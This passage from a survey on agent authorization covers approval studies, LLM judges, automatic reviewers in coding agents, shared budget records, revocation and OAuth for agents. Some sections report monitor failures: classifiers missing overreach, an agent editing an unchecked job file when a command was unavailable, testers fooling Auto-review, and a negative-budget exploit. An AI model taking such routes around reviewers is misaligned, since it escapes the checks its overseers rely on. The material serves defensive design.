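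The group with rules blocked about 40% of the excess actions, compared with 60% for those who decided on every action themselves and 54% for those with a reviewing model. The rules group blocked fewer mostly because its participants approved excess actions themselves. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent those decisions back to them, and then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they saw. Only 15 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group ran automatically.

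Yan's results do not explain why this group approved more, because participants with rules saw only the actions that needed their approval under their own rules, and later recruits all joined this group rather than being assigned at random. Some approvals were also reasonable. For example, calling the airport to confirm a flight counted as excess, but nearly everyone allowed it, and users are entitled to extend their own tasks. Still, the study gives little reason to expect that people will settle hard cases beforehand.

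Software could instead infer rules from past approvals. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue. They also recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent that is refused one command for deleting a folder could reasonably try another.

### Exploring before asking

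In a staged grant, the agent begins with the limited exploration that Zhou and Zhang recommend and requests more access only once it knows what it needs. To check the figures, the assistant might first list the ledgers' names and date ranges, then ask to read the returns ledger for one quarter. The user can judge that request more easily than an initial request to read every ledger.

In its request, the agent should explain what the extra access would allow and whether a less intrusive alternative exists. Zhou and Zhang also suggest grouping related tool calls into one decision and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. If the user has approved reading the ledger for that quarter, the assistant should not have to ask again for each page.

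Anthropic's data offer some indirect support for grouping permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans because they dislike the proposed work rather than the access it needs, but users are at least reading the plans.

Exploration has its own risks. A list of file names can reveal a planned merger, and reading too much early in a run was the most common kind of drift that Cao and colleagues found. Granting permissions in stages also doesn't settle who approves the next stage, but it makes that decision smaller and better informed, whether a person or a model makes it.

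### A judge that estimates risk and uncertainty

*Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) proposes dividing decisions between a model and a person. The design extends task-based access control, in which permissions last only as long as a task, to tasks nobody has written a policy for.

An agent submits its goal to a language model acting as judge. The judge receives a list of tools, general principles such as preferring read-only access, and a risk score $\rho(s)$ for each tool $s$, which the organization bases on how critical the tool is. It writes a policy for the task and works out two numbers. The first is the risk $R$ of the whole task, for which Fleming and colleagues suggest taking the riskiest tool in the policy. The second is $v$, the judge's uncertainty about its own policy, between 0 and 1. With $S$ as the set of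 tools in the policy,

$$R = \max_{s \in S} \rho(s),$$

and the system asks a human security officer to decide if

$$R > \theta_{\text{risk}} \quad \text{or} \quad v > \theta_{\text{uncertainty}},$$

where the organization sets the two thresholds. Otherwise, the system issues a short-lived token without asking anyone.

In one of the paper's two examples, an agent wants to isolate a compromised database, copy its outgoing traffic to a sandbox and restore a backup. Changing the firewall has a risk score of 9.5 out of 10 and restoring the backup 7.0, so $R = 9.5$. This exceeds the risk threshold of 8.0, and the judge's uncertainty of 0.75 exceeds its threshold of 0.6, so an analyst reviews the plan and the agent then gets a token that lasts about ten minutes. In the other example, an agent reads new sales leads and posts the total to Slack. The risk is 3.0 and the uncertainty 0.10, so the system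 approves the task automatically.

Both examples are hypothetical, with numbers that Fleming and colleagues chose. They ran no experiment, so nobody knows how often such a judge would escalate the right requests.

Scoring only by the riskiest tool also misses risks that arise from combining tools. Reading leads and posting to Slack scores 3.0 even if the agent posts customers' names to a channel that outsiders can read. Fleming and colleagues allow other formulas, such as a weighted sum, but adding separate scores still doesn't account for where the data go.

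The uncertainty estimate is harder still to trust. A developer could run the judge several times, or ask several models, and measure how much the resulting policies differ. This would reveal when the judge is guessing, but not when it makes the same mistake every time, for example because the agent's description of its goal contains misleading text. Fleming and colleagues recognize that an agent could word its goal to obtain excessive permissions. They leave defences against this, and the calibration of uncertainty, to future work.

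### Automatic review in coding agents

Coding agents already use reviewing models at scale. OpenAI's Codex works in a sandbox where it can edit chosen files and run local commands. It must request approval for anything outside the sandbox, such as contacting a website. When Auto-review is on, a second agent reviews these requests in place of the user, considering the user's intent and the likely damage. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same, but the reviewer can still approve individual actions beyond them.

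Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate the effect in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. Of the other 720, the reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer route in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720 requests.

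Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those in the project without review, and sends most other actions, including shell commands and starting a subagent, to a classifier. The classifier first runs a quick check that flags anything suspicious, then a slower one that reasons about the flagged actions. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

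The developers published these error rates:

| Reviewer | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that overstepped the user's request | Missed 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| Codex | Real requests that users had approved | Refused 0.9% |
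| Codex | Synthetic actions that overstepped the user's request | Missed 9.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections | Missed 0.7% |

The companies used different tests, so the table does not rank their products. The 17% miss rate is the most realistic but represents only about nine actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

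Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested this weakness with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling "my stale job" when similar jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unauthorized changes, partly because some were never checked. When the command for cancelling jobs was unavailable, an agent could edit the file that listed the jobs, and the classifier does not check such edits. Even among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones.

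Ji, Li and colleagues stress that the test's rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because the test placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. It also used an early version of auto mode, and Anthropic has since improved the classifier. The result suggests that automatic review is weakest when a request is so vague that it is hard to tell whether the agent is working out what the request covers or going beyond it.

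Despite these errors, automatic review is replacing manual approval. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscriptions in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, while sessions launched by other programs still started in manual mode.

The trend extends beyond coding. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, in which 70% said they now let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. Some may have replaced that approval with automatic checks or later review. But only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

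### Whether a model may decide

The argument for letting a model decide is that it can consider the circumstances of a request, which a fixed rule cannot, and does not tire as people do. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its block rate did not fall during long sessions. Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because a model graded the harm and people may use the two modes for different work.

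The main objection is that text that misleads the agent may also mislead the reviewer. Anthropic therefore hides tool outputs and the agent's own explanations from its classifier, which sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. This keeps the classifier from directly reading instructions on a web page or a hijacked agent's justifications. However, the classifier sometimes lacks evidence it needs. For example, if the agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found that name in a reliable list or made it up.

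Subagents complicate this defence because, if an orchestrator passes on a planted request, the subagent's classifier would treat it as the user's instruction. Claude Code therefore checks each task when the orchestrator delegates it, and reviews the subagent's actions before the results return, though this second check only adds a warning.

In tests of prompt injection that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against its models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, so the models themselves provided almost all the protection. Auto-review made more difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers had misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that they do not expect such systems to offer firm guarantees. They also warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that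 deliberately hides its intentions.

A reviewer needs the authority to expand an agent's permissions as well as the accuracy to judge requests. A model has no such authority of its own, but a user or company can lend it some, within limits that the model cannot change. Its approvals then work like a flexible rule agreed in advance. Auto mode partly follows this pattern. Its classifier should never approve sending secrets outside, for example, and organizations can add prohibitions that apply even when a user asks for the action. But the classifier itself applies these prohibitions, so they are less certain to hold than a limit enforced by fixed code. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that users of commercial agents often have little or no control over automatic reviewers.

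On this evidence, the most defensible arrangement is for fixed code to enforce an outer limit, a model to approve routine requests within it, and a person entitled to grant more to decide on anything beyond it after seeing the consequences. A person who gets three requests instead of 720 is more likely to read them. But fewer prompts may not be enough. In Yan's study, the reviewing model referred all seven excess actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

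## Whether a credential is enough or a shared record is needed

A service that receives an agent's request has to determine whether the agent's permission still holds, whoever granted it. One approach is to put everything the service needs into a signed token, such as a macaroon, which the service can check on its own if it has the right key. But the token only contains information from when it was issued, so the service can't tell from it whether another agent has since spent the budget, an earlier attempt at the same action succeeded, or the user has withdrawn the grant. Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that authorization also depends on a record of what has happened, shared by all the agents working on a task. Muruaga's Agentic Principal Chain keeps such a record of a session's history and budgets.

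### One purchase, two subagents

Suppose a user allows an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates the search to two subagents and gives each a token that permits one purchase. Each subagent finds the item and buys it, so the user ends up with two. Both tokens were genuine and neither subagent exceeded its limit. Attenuation doesn't prevent this, because each token's limit is no broader than the delegating agent's own.

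*Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents cannot protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending, however carefully. For example, if the budget is 10 and nothing has been spent, two agents can each validly spend 6, for a total of 12.

A shared count can still fail if both subagents check it at once, so the record must check the remaining number and reserve part of it in one indivisible step. The first request to arrive gets the reservation, and the record refuses the other.

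Wei and Xiong prove that this protects the limit for any number of subagents. Let $B$ be the limit, $r$ the amount reserved for unfinished purchases and $c$ the amount already spent. The record accepts a new reservation of size $a$ only if

$$r + c + a \leq B.$$

When a purchase succeeds, its amount moves from $r$ to $c$ and the total stays the same. If a purchase definitely fails, $r$ falls. So $r + c$ never exceeds $B$, and neither does $c$. But this guarantee covers only one task, so someone who splits a goal into $n$ tasks, each with its own budget $B$, can spend $nB$. Wei and Xiong would prevent this by also limiting the total across all of a user's tasks.

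Another solution is to divide the budget instead of sharing it. In *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents that work together, an agent that delegates work also gives up part of its own budget. If the budget allows only one purchase, only one subagent can receive it. The drawback is that a subagent cannot use another's unspent share. The software also has to reject negative amounts. An early version of Concordat accepted them, so an agent could increase its own budget by delegating a negative amount.

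*Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, divides allowances in a similar way. Its method uses the programming language Rust to prevent a program from spending the same allowance twice, and returns any allowance a subagent leaves unspent to its parent. This works within one program because the language tracks who owns each allowance. A token sent over a network is easier to reuse. If a subagent presents the same one-purchase token to two shops, neither shop knows about the other's sale. The token could name a single shop, but that shop would still have to record that it had accepted the token.

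### A purchase that may have gone through

Suppose the subagent with the reservation places an order and gets no reply. The order may never have reached the shop, or the shop may have completed it and the confirmation got lost. The user may get two items if the subagent tries again, or none if it gives up.

The usual remedy is a stable operation identifier, a label that stays the same every time a program attempts the same operation. If a shop has already processed an order with that identifier, it treats any later order with the same identifier as a duplicate and doesn't fill it.

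This works well for conventional programs, which repeat the same request. After a timeout, an agent may instead make a new plan, such as choosing a slightly different product, splitting the order in two or trying another shop. Zhou and Zhang point out that the new request may then lack the old identifier. Even if it had the identifier, another shop would have no record of the first order.

The reservation can protect the user here, as long as the record doesn't release it too early. The design in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) saves a reservation before the agent sends the request. The reservation specifies the recipient, the maximum charge and the operation identifier. It still counts against the budget while the outcome is unknown, even if a program crashes. No matter how the agent rewrites its order, the new order needs its own reservation,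 and none is available if the limit is one.

The drawback is that a failed order can block a legitimate one until somebody finds out what happened. This requires checking with the shop, and some services reject duplicate requests without revealing whether the original succeeded.

Wei and Xiong state that their guarantee holds regardless of retries, but it depends on the shop as well as the record. If an agent resends an order with the same identifier to a shop that ignores identifiers, the shop may sell two items while the record shows one. To rule this out, they assume that services either recognize repeated identifiers or let the record system look up the outcome. If a shop does neither, it is safer not to retry automatically.

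### What revocation can still stop

Revocation means withdrawing a grant before it expires. What it achieves depends on how far the action has progressed:

| Stage | What revocation stops | What it cannot stop by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent sends a request | The request, if the enforcement point knows about the revocation | Use of data that the agent has already read |
| After the agent sends it | A retry | The original request, unless the service can cancel it |
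| After the service completes it | Further requests | The completed purchase, or a recipient's use of a delivered email |

If the order times out, revoking the grant prevents a second attempt, but the user still doesn't know whether the first one succeeded. The record should therefore keep the reservation even after the grant ends.

Wei and Xiong distinguish actions by how easy they are to reverse. Reading a file changes nothing, and an agent can often undo an edit with some effort. Payments, disclosures and physical actions usually have no practical remedy. Wei and Xiong would require fresh human approval for these, which makes sense because revocation is likely to come too late.

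A subagent can also keep working on a plan after the orchestrator has dropped it. If the orchestrator decides to rent the item instead of buying it, a subagent that is still looking for one to buy has a valid token, and the shop has no reason to refuse its order. The surrounding software has to revoke the token when the plan changes.

In Wei and Xiong's design, every grant has a version number. When someone revokes the grant, the record moves to the next version and rejects new reservations under the old one. The subagent might continue searching, but it could not start a purchase. If it had already placed an order, someone would have to cancel the order separately.

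### Withdrawing one link in a graph

A simpler way to stop abandoned subagents is to revoke everything below the agent that started them, as Dantuluri and Sundi's broker does with tokens. *xChk* (2026) describes a production system that does the same when someone deletes a parent agent. Revoking everything can interrupt work that somebody else has authorized. For example, if the sales and legal departments both delegate to the same reviewing agent, legal should still be able to use it after sales withdraws its delegation.

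Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose revoking a single link. They represent delegations as a graph $G$, with an arrow from each delegator to the agent that receives the permission. Let $\mathrm{reach}(G)$ be the agents that a chain of valid links connects to a trusted starting point, such as a user. Revoking link $e$ removes the permission from

$$T(e) = \mathrm{reach}(G) \setminus \mathrm{reach}(G \setminus \{e\}),$$

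which is the set of agents whose every chain included $e$. When sales withdraws, the reviewer is not in this set because the chain through legal remains. Any agent to which the reviewer has delegated keeps its permission for the same reason.

If both departments withdraw at once, the software has to remove both links before it calculates who loses access. If it calculated the effect of each withdrawal separately, it would treat the other link as still supporting the reviewer, who would keep a permission that nobody grants any more. In randomly generated graphs, this mistake left at least one agent with access it should have lost in about 21% of the cases tested.

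The surviving link must also be for the same permission. If only sales had allowed the reviewer to read customer records, that access should end when the sales link is lost, even if the delegation from legal remains. VERA's guarantee therefore applies separately to the graph for each permission. It also assumes that either department can authorize the reviewer alone. If both had to agree, losing either link should end the permission, and the formula would give the wrong answer.

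Liu and colleagues tested VERA on 500 runs of agents built with LangGraph, a programming toolkit, covering 25 combinations of workflow and input. In 320 withdrawals where a shared agent (one with more than one parent) had another valid link, VERA preserved the agent's access every time, while revoking everything downstream always cut it off. Revocation confined to one organization failed in all 880 cases where an agent in another organization should have lost access. VERA's perfect score follows from its own definition of the right answer. The more informative result is that 13 of the 25 combinations included a shared agent, although these were controlled workflows and do not show how common sharing is in companies.

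VERA doesn't need a central service to approve each action. Organizations sign the delegations they make and the full list of delegations that each of their agents has accepted, so nobody can hide a surviving link. Services can check a revocation against these signed documents. But a service can act on a revocation only after receiving it, and VERA leaves delivery to other software. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating the exposure as

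$$v(T + \delta),$$

where $v$ is the rate at which an agent makes requests, $T$ is how long a permission stays valid without renewal, and $\delta$ is the delay in delivering the revocation. An agent making two requests per second, with a lifetime of 60 seconds and a delay of 5, could make 130 requests after the user had revoked its permission.

### How SAGA and MiniScope end access

A system can reduce this exposure by making tokens run out quickly. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) uses a central registry called the Provider. To contact another agent, an agent gets a one-time key from the Provider and uses it to obtain a token from the receiving agent. The token has an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. The receiving agent counts the requests, so the two agents can communicate without the Provider until the token runs out.

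A user can block a particular agent or deactivate one of their own. The Provider then stops issuing keys for that contact, but a token already in use may keep working until it reaches one of its limits. Syros and colleagues write in one place that blocking also ends the use of existing tokens, but the checks they specify for each request cover only who holds the token, when it expires and how often the agent has used it.

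Raising the maximum number of requests per token saves time but increases exposure. An agent making 100 requests must visit the Provider ten times if each token allows 10 requests, but only once if each allows 100. With the higher limit, however, a hijacked agent could make all 100 requests before it had to return. With a limit of 10, SAGA added 0.165 seconds to each of three test tasks, less than 0.6% of the total time.

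Developers can't always give a credential a short lifetime. In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), credentials for Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines, can expire after 60 seconds, but the temporary credentials for Amazon's cloud must last at least 15 minutes. An agent can do a lot in 15 minutes, so these credentials also need a narrow scope.

MiniScope relies on a stored record instead. Its session token identifies an entry in a database of permissions, and the software checks that entry at every tool call. A user can edit the entry during a session and block the next call. Each session has its own copy of the permissions, so the edit has to reach the copy in use. Zhu and colleagues measured a 1% to 6% increase in running time, which includes both working out the permissions and checking them. They tested only single agents, so their figures don't measure the overhead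 of keeping the record consistent across many agents.

### What a shared record costs

Updating a record takes very little time if it sits on the same machine. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) measured a median of 2.6 microseconds to reserve part of a budget and confirm its use. But that test kept the record in memory, without the second copy and crash recovery that a company would need before relying on it for real payments.

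*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) gives more realistic figures for SAGA's Provider. With agents and servers on different continents, contacting the Provider added about 0.3 seconds, or about 2.5 seconds in a version that could tolerate a compromised server. The language models took between 8 and 34 seconds to produce their output in the same tasks, so even the slower check would be acceptable before a payment. It would be harder to justify before every file an agent reads, where a short-lived token usually carries less risk. The slower version also handled only about 1% as many requests as the ordinary one, which matters more than the delay if thousands of agents use the same registry.

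An outage of a central record can also halt all the work that depends on it. Wei and Xiong require the system to refuse an action if it cannot reach the record, so even agents with plenty of budget left would be unable to make purchases. Letting agents continue without the check would avoid this, but it would remove the protection while nobody can see what they have spent.

Laws and colleagues showed that an attacker who compromised the Provider, and so controlled the record, could discard a user's request to revoke an agent and report that the revocation had succeeded. Ordinary backup copies don't solve this, because they protect only against servers that stop working. To tolerate $f$ compromised servers, the secure version needs $3f + 1$ copies that agree on each change.

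Laws and colleagues also tried lower-overhead methods that detect misconduct after it happens. One compares the requests that reach the Provider with the changes in its database, and kept about 95% of the original capacity. In another, an auditor registers a test agent, revokes it and then tries to contact it. This kept about 85%, but it works only if the Provider cannot tell the auditor from an ordinary user. Laws and colleagues suggest reserving the higher-overhead version for the agents with the most privileges and accepting delayed detection for others.

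Sharing a record between organizations is harder because they must agree on who runs it and trust what it contains. Syros and colleagues leave cooperation between several Providers to future work. Dividing the budget avoids some of the problem. A customer with a $500 budget could allot $300 to an agent at one company and $200 to an agent at another, and each company could track its own agent's spending. But neither agent could then make a $400 purchase, even though the total budget would cover it. The customer would also depend on both companies to count honestly and obey a revocation. Wei and Xiong acknowledge that a record cannot stop a service that accepts a revocation and acts anyway.

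## Whether existing identity standards are enough

Companies whose agents work together need a common way to identify an agent and state what it may do. Many online services already use OAuth for this with ordinary software, so some researchers want to extend it to agents. Others think that OAuth describes permissions in the wrong terms and that agents need a new model of authority.

### Adding agents to OAuth

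In *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue that a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent represents and what that person has allowed it to do. They build on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth in which a provider issues an *ID token* with information about the logged-in user. They propose adding one token that describes the agent and another that records the delegation.

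In their design, the user logs in to the provider, registers the agent there and issues the delegation token, which authorizes the agent to do limited tasks. A service that receives a request from the agent can verify the user's token and the delegation token through the same provider. Companies could therefore keep most of their existing login systems.

The extra tokens matter because an agent that logs in with its user's credentials looks like the user to the service. In one of the paper's examples, a physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal and recommends a diagnosis. The portal treats the agent as having a physician's full abilities and gives it a patient's records, including a specialist's video that the agent can't process. If the agent's credentials had included this limitation, the portal could have requested human review of the video.

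South and colleagues prefer to limit an agent's permissions by resource rather than by task, because an organization can list its resources. A user might write that the agent may use the folders for project Alpha but not the financial ones. A language model turns this into a formal rule, and the user checks it. South and colleagues acknowledge that the model may mistranslate the request, that users may have to sign in repeatedly and that identity providers would become a larger privacy risk. They argue that even an imperfect system would be safer than current practice.

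The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also favours building on existing standards. Its *Back to the Future* points out that many of the problems with agents are decades old. People share their passwords with agents, and developers give agents long-lived keys that work for anyone who obtains them. Existing standards provide short-lived tokens for a single service and ways to make stolen tokens useless. NIST concedes that OAuth scopes are often too broad, and points to Rich Authorization Requests, a newer standard that lets a program ask for more specific permissions.

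Ibrahim and Li object that a token's contents are fixed once a server issues it, while an agent may choose actions that nobody thought to list. Passing authority through several agents can also require nested tokens. As a compromise, their overlay keeps a company's existing access rules but checks the delegations again at each request.

### What token exchange records

When the assistant hands the draft report to a reviewing agent at another company, the reviewer needs its own token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines a standard way to get one. A program sends the authorization server a *subject token*, which represents the person it is acting for. It can add an *actor token*, which represents the program that will act. The server then decides whether to issue a new token.

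The new token can take two forms. Under *impersonation*, it identifies only the user, so the service that receives it cannot distinguish the agent from the user. Under *delegation*, it names the user as the subject and the agent as the actor. If that agent delegates to a second agent, the server can nest the first agent's name inside the second agent's entry. The reviewer's token would then name the user as the subject, the reviewer as the current actor and the assistant as an earlier actor.

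This record helps investigators work out who did what, but it doesn't limit what the reviewer can do. The same token could have the scope "read documents and send mail", although the reviewer only needs to read the draft. Jones and colleagues mention that a new token may be narrower than the old one and suggest using scopes to reduce abuse, but they do not require attenuation and leave it to the authorization server.

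A service must base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the service can't use them to make up for a missing limit. The authorization server would therefore have to apply Red Hat's rule, which grants only the permissions that every actor in the chain has, before it issues the token. The standard also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the user revokes the assistant's token, the reviewer's token may keep working until it expires, unless developers have added a way to pass the revocation on.

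Two proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, would improve the record. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve and validate the chain of actors, with different rules about how much of it to disclose. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent agents acting for users in several kinds of token. Both are individual drafts rather than adopted standards. McGuinness's April version was due to expire on 1 November 2026, and the June version by Prasad and colleagues expires on 17 December.

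Even a verified list of actors would not limit what the last one may do. Transaction Tokens, another specification under development, come closer to setting such a limit. According to NIST, they would pass authorization information along the chain to help ensure that permissions narrow with each delegation.

### Authority as a set of effects

For Wei and Xiong, better tokens would leave the basic problem unsolved, because permissions name interfaces such as "send mail" while users care about consequences. They propose a model called Agentic Access Control (AGAC), which defines authority as a set of effects. An effect is

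$$e = (\mathit{act},\ r,\ \mathit{recipients},\ \delta),$$

where $\mathit{act}$ is an action such as disclosing or spending, $r$ is the resource, and $\delta$ is an optional amount, such as a sum of money. Sending the summary to Alice and sending it to Bob are different effects, even though the agent uses the same mail tool for both.

The model has five *control planes*, each of which answers a different question about an action:

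| Plane | Question | Mechanism | In the office example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | What authority does the task have? | A grant for this task only | Alice may receive the reviewed summary |
| Plan | What will the agent use? | A comparison of the plan's effects with the grant | Uploading records to the hosted service would need a larger grant |
| Delegation | Who else acts? | Attenuation | The reviewer may read only the draft |
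| Flow | Where do the data go? | Labels on the data | A summary keeps the restrictions on the records behind it |
| State | Is the authority still valid? | Reservations and version numbers | The email cannot go out after the user withdraws the grant |

An action has to satisfy all five planes, so the model combines attenuation, task-based grants, data labels and a shared record. Wei and Xiong compared 55 recent systems against the model and found strong methods for each plane, but no system that covered all five.

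To determine what a tool call might do, the model uses an *effect contract*, a signed description of every effect the call could have, including effects on other services. Write $\kappa(c)$ for the contract of call $c$, $\mathrm{Effects}(c)$ for what the call actually does, and $C$ for the effects that the grant allows. The call stays within the grant if

$$\mathrm{Effects}(c) \subseteq \kappa(c) \subseteq C.$$

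Software can check that the contract lies within the grant. Someone else has to ensure that the contract is true.

Wei and Xiong prove five theorems. Delegation cannot add authority, and text that an agent reads cannot enlarge its grant. Every effect that occurs lies within the grant. Shared budgets hold even when several agents act at once, and a request can pass through several checks without losing a restriction. The proofs are short, and most of the difficulty lies in their assumptions:

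- Grants and contracts arrive signed, through a channel separate from ordinary data.
- Each contract includes every effect that its call can have.
- An enforcement point checks every effect and refuses calls with unknown contracts.
- The shared record makes each reservation in one indivisible step, and blocks actions when it is unavailable. Services recognize repeated requests or let the system look up the outcome.
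- Labels and restrictions keep their meaning when they pass from one system to another.

The assumption about contracts is the hardest to satisfy. If a software update makes a mail tool send copies to an archive run by another company, the old contract no longer covers everything the tool does. The check would still pass, and the report would reach someone the user never approved. Wei and Xiong acknowledge that a wrong contract breaks the guarantee without warning. For services whose code outsiders cannot inspect, they would assemble contracts from documentation, software analysis and observed behaviour.

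A contract can also be true but too broad to be useful. Suppose the mail service certifies only that a call sends mail, without specifying the recipient. The contract then covers sending the summary to Bob, so the model has to refuse even the message to Alice. Such services would have to describe their operations more precisely before an agent with a narrow grant could use them.

Wei and Xiong specified the model but did not measure any deployed system. Nobody yet knows how often real contracts would be wrong or how much legitimate work the model would block.

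### How a restriction gets lost

A policy to "send summary S to Alice" can become a credential that means "may send mail", which the mail service then checks only for validity. Wei and Xiong analyse this loss as a failure of translation between systems. Suppose a request passes through two enforcement points. The first applies the rules $R_1$. The second should apply $R_2$, but receives a translation of those rules, $\tau(R_2)$. Together they allow only effects in

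$$[\![R_1]\!] \cap [\![\tau(R_2)]\!],$$

where the double brackets again stand for the effects that a set of rules allows. If the translation drops a restriction, $[\![\tau(R_2)]\!]$ becomes larger than $[\![R_2]\!]$. The approved policy $P$ still holds if every effect that the two checks jointly allow lies within it:

$$[\![R_1]\!] \cap [\![\tau(R_2)]\!] \subseteq [\![P]\!].$$

This condition allows some checks to be broad. The mail service can keep accepting "may send mail" if a gateway in front of it checks the recipient and the attachment, because only the email to Alice passes both. But the agent must not be able to bypass the gateway. If the agent holds the mail token, it can contact the service directly, and only the broad check remains. MiniScope avoids this by never giving the agent the user's real credentials.

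The theorem about lost restrictions also assumes that a system refuses to translate a permission that the receiving service cannot express. Ordinary systems may lack this safeguard. A system that issues a "send mail" token for the policy about Alice substitutes a broader permission instead of refusing.

Existing tokens can therefore be enough inside one company that puts a strict gateway in front of every service. Between companies, the request usually has to carry the restriction. Rich Authorization Requests might be able to do this, but the receiving service must understand and enforce the restriction. The effects-based model depends on this too, but it provides a precise test of whether the restriction has been preserved, which an OAuth scope does not.

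### What agent frameworks provide by default

Developers often build agents with frameworks, which supply ready-made code for running tools and passing work between agents. Dantuluri and Sundi compared three frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and the MCP authorization specification against eight requirements. They also rated nine identity and authorization standards, three of which are in the table: token exchange, Biscuit, and SPIFFE, which gives each running program a cryptographic identity.

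| Requirement | The three frameworks | MCP | Token exchange | SPIFFE | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace authority back to a person | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Only narrow permissions when delegating | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Tie each credential to its holder | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Use short-lived credentials | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Replace keys automatically | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |
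| Revoke authority promptly | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Keep a complete log that reveals tampering | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Make decisions outside the model | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |

Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph. They used the real software but replaced the language model with a scripted agent, and calls outside the agent's task went through. They inspected the code that executes tools in CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the specifications for MCP and the other standards. The experiment therefore confirms the missing protection only in LangGraph, and the other ratings depend on how the researchers interpreted code or documents.

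The ratings are not entirely consistent. MCP gets partial credit for replacing keys and for revocation in the comparison with the frameworks, but none for logging. In the comparison of standards, it gets partial credit for logging and none for the other two. Dantuluri and Sundi invite readers to scrutinize individual ratings.

The frameworks' scores also measure their defaults, not what developers can build with them. None of the three is presented as an authorization system, so a developer who wants these protections has to add them. The defaults matter because a developer who adds nothing gets an agent whose permissions depend on the model's own judgment.

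By these ratings, revocation and logging are the only requirements that none of the nine standards fully meets. This supports extending and combining existing standards, as Dantuluri and Sundi did in their broker. But no standard yet specifies both how to issue a narrower, short-lived token tied to the subagent and how to ensure that software outside the model checks it.

### Servers without authentication

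Better standards won't help on servers that don't use the existing ones. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used two search engines for internet-connected systems to find 28,715 possible MCP servers. They sent each the protocol's opening message and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. In a random sample of 100 of these, 99 were real MCP servers.

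Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without any authentication, 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, and 2,312 (29.00%) used a fixed token or key. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, so most open servers may have little worth stealing. However, one was a company's customer database, left open by mistake, with more than 5,000 records that included names, addresses and phone numbers.

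Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Some could let an attacker take over a user's account. The most widespread kind, which affected 96.6% of the servers, involved *dynamic client registration*, which lets a program register itself with an authorization server automatically.

Zhou and colleagues chose the 119 servers from the 1,118 OAuth servers that advertised automatic registration, so flaws in that feature were more likely to appear than in a random sample. They also had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls, which may have been better protected. The result shows that implementing OAuth correctly for agents is difficult, but it does not give the flaw rate for all 2,428 servers.

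A later study, *Exposed by Design* (2026), found that 380 of 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. That count includes servers with fixed tokens or keys, so the comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%. The samples also differ, so the two studies do not show that security got worse. *Exposed by Design* also found that some fixed tokens were predictable or empty, which gives no more protection than leaving the server open.

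### The state of the standards

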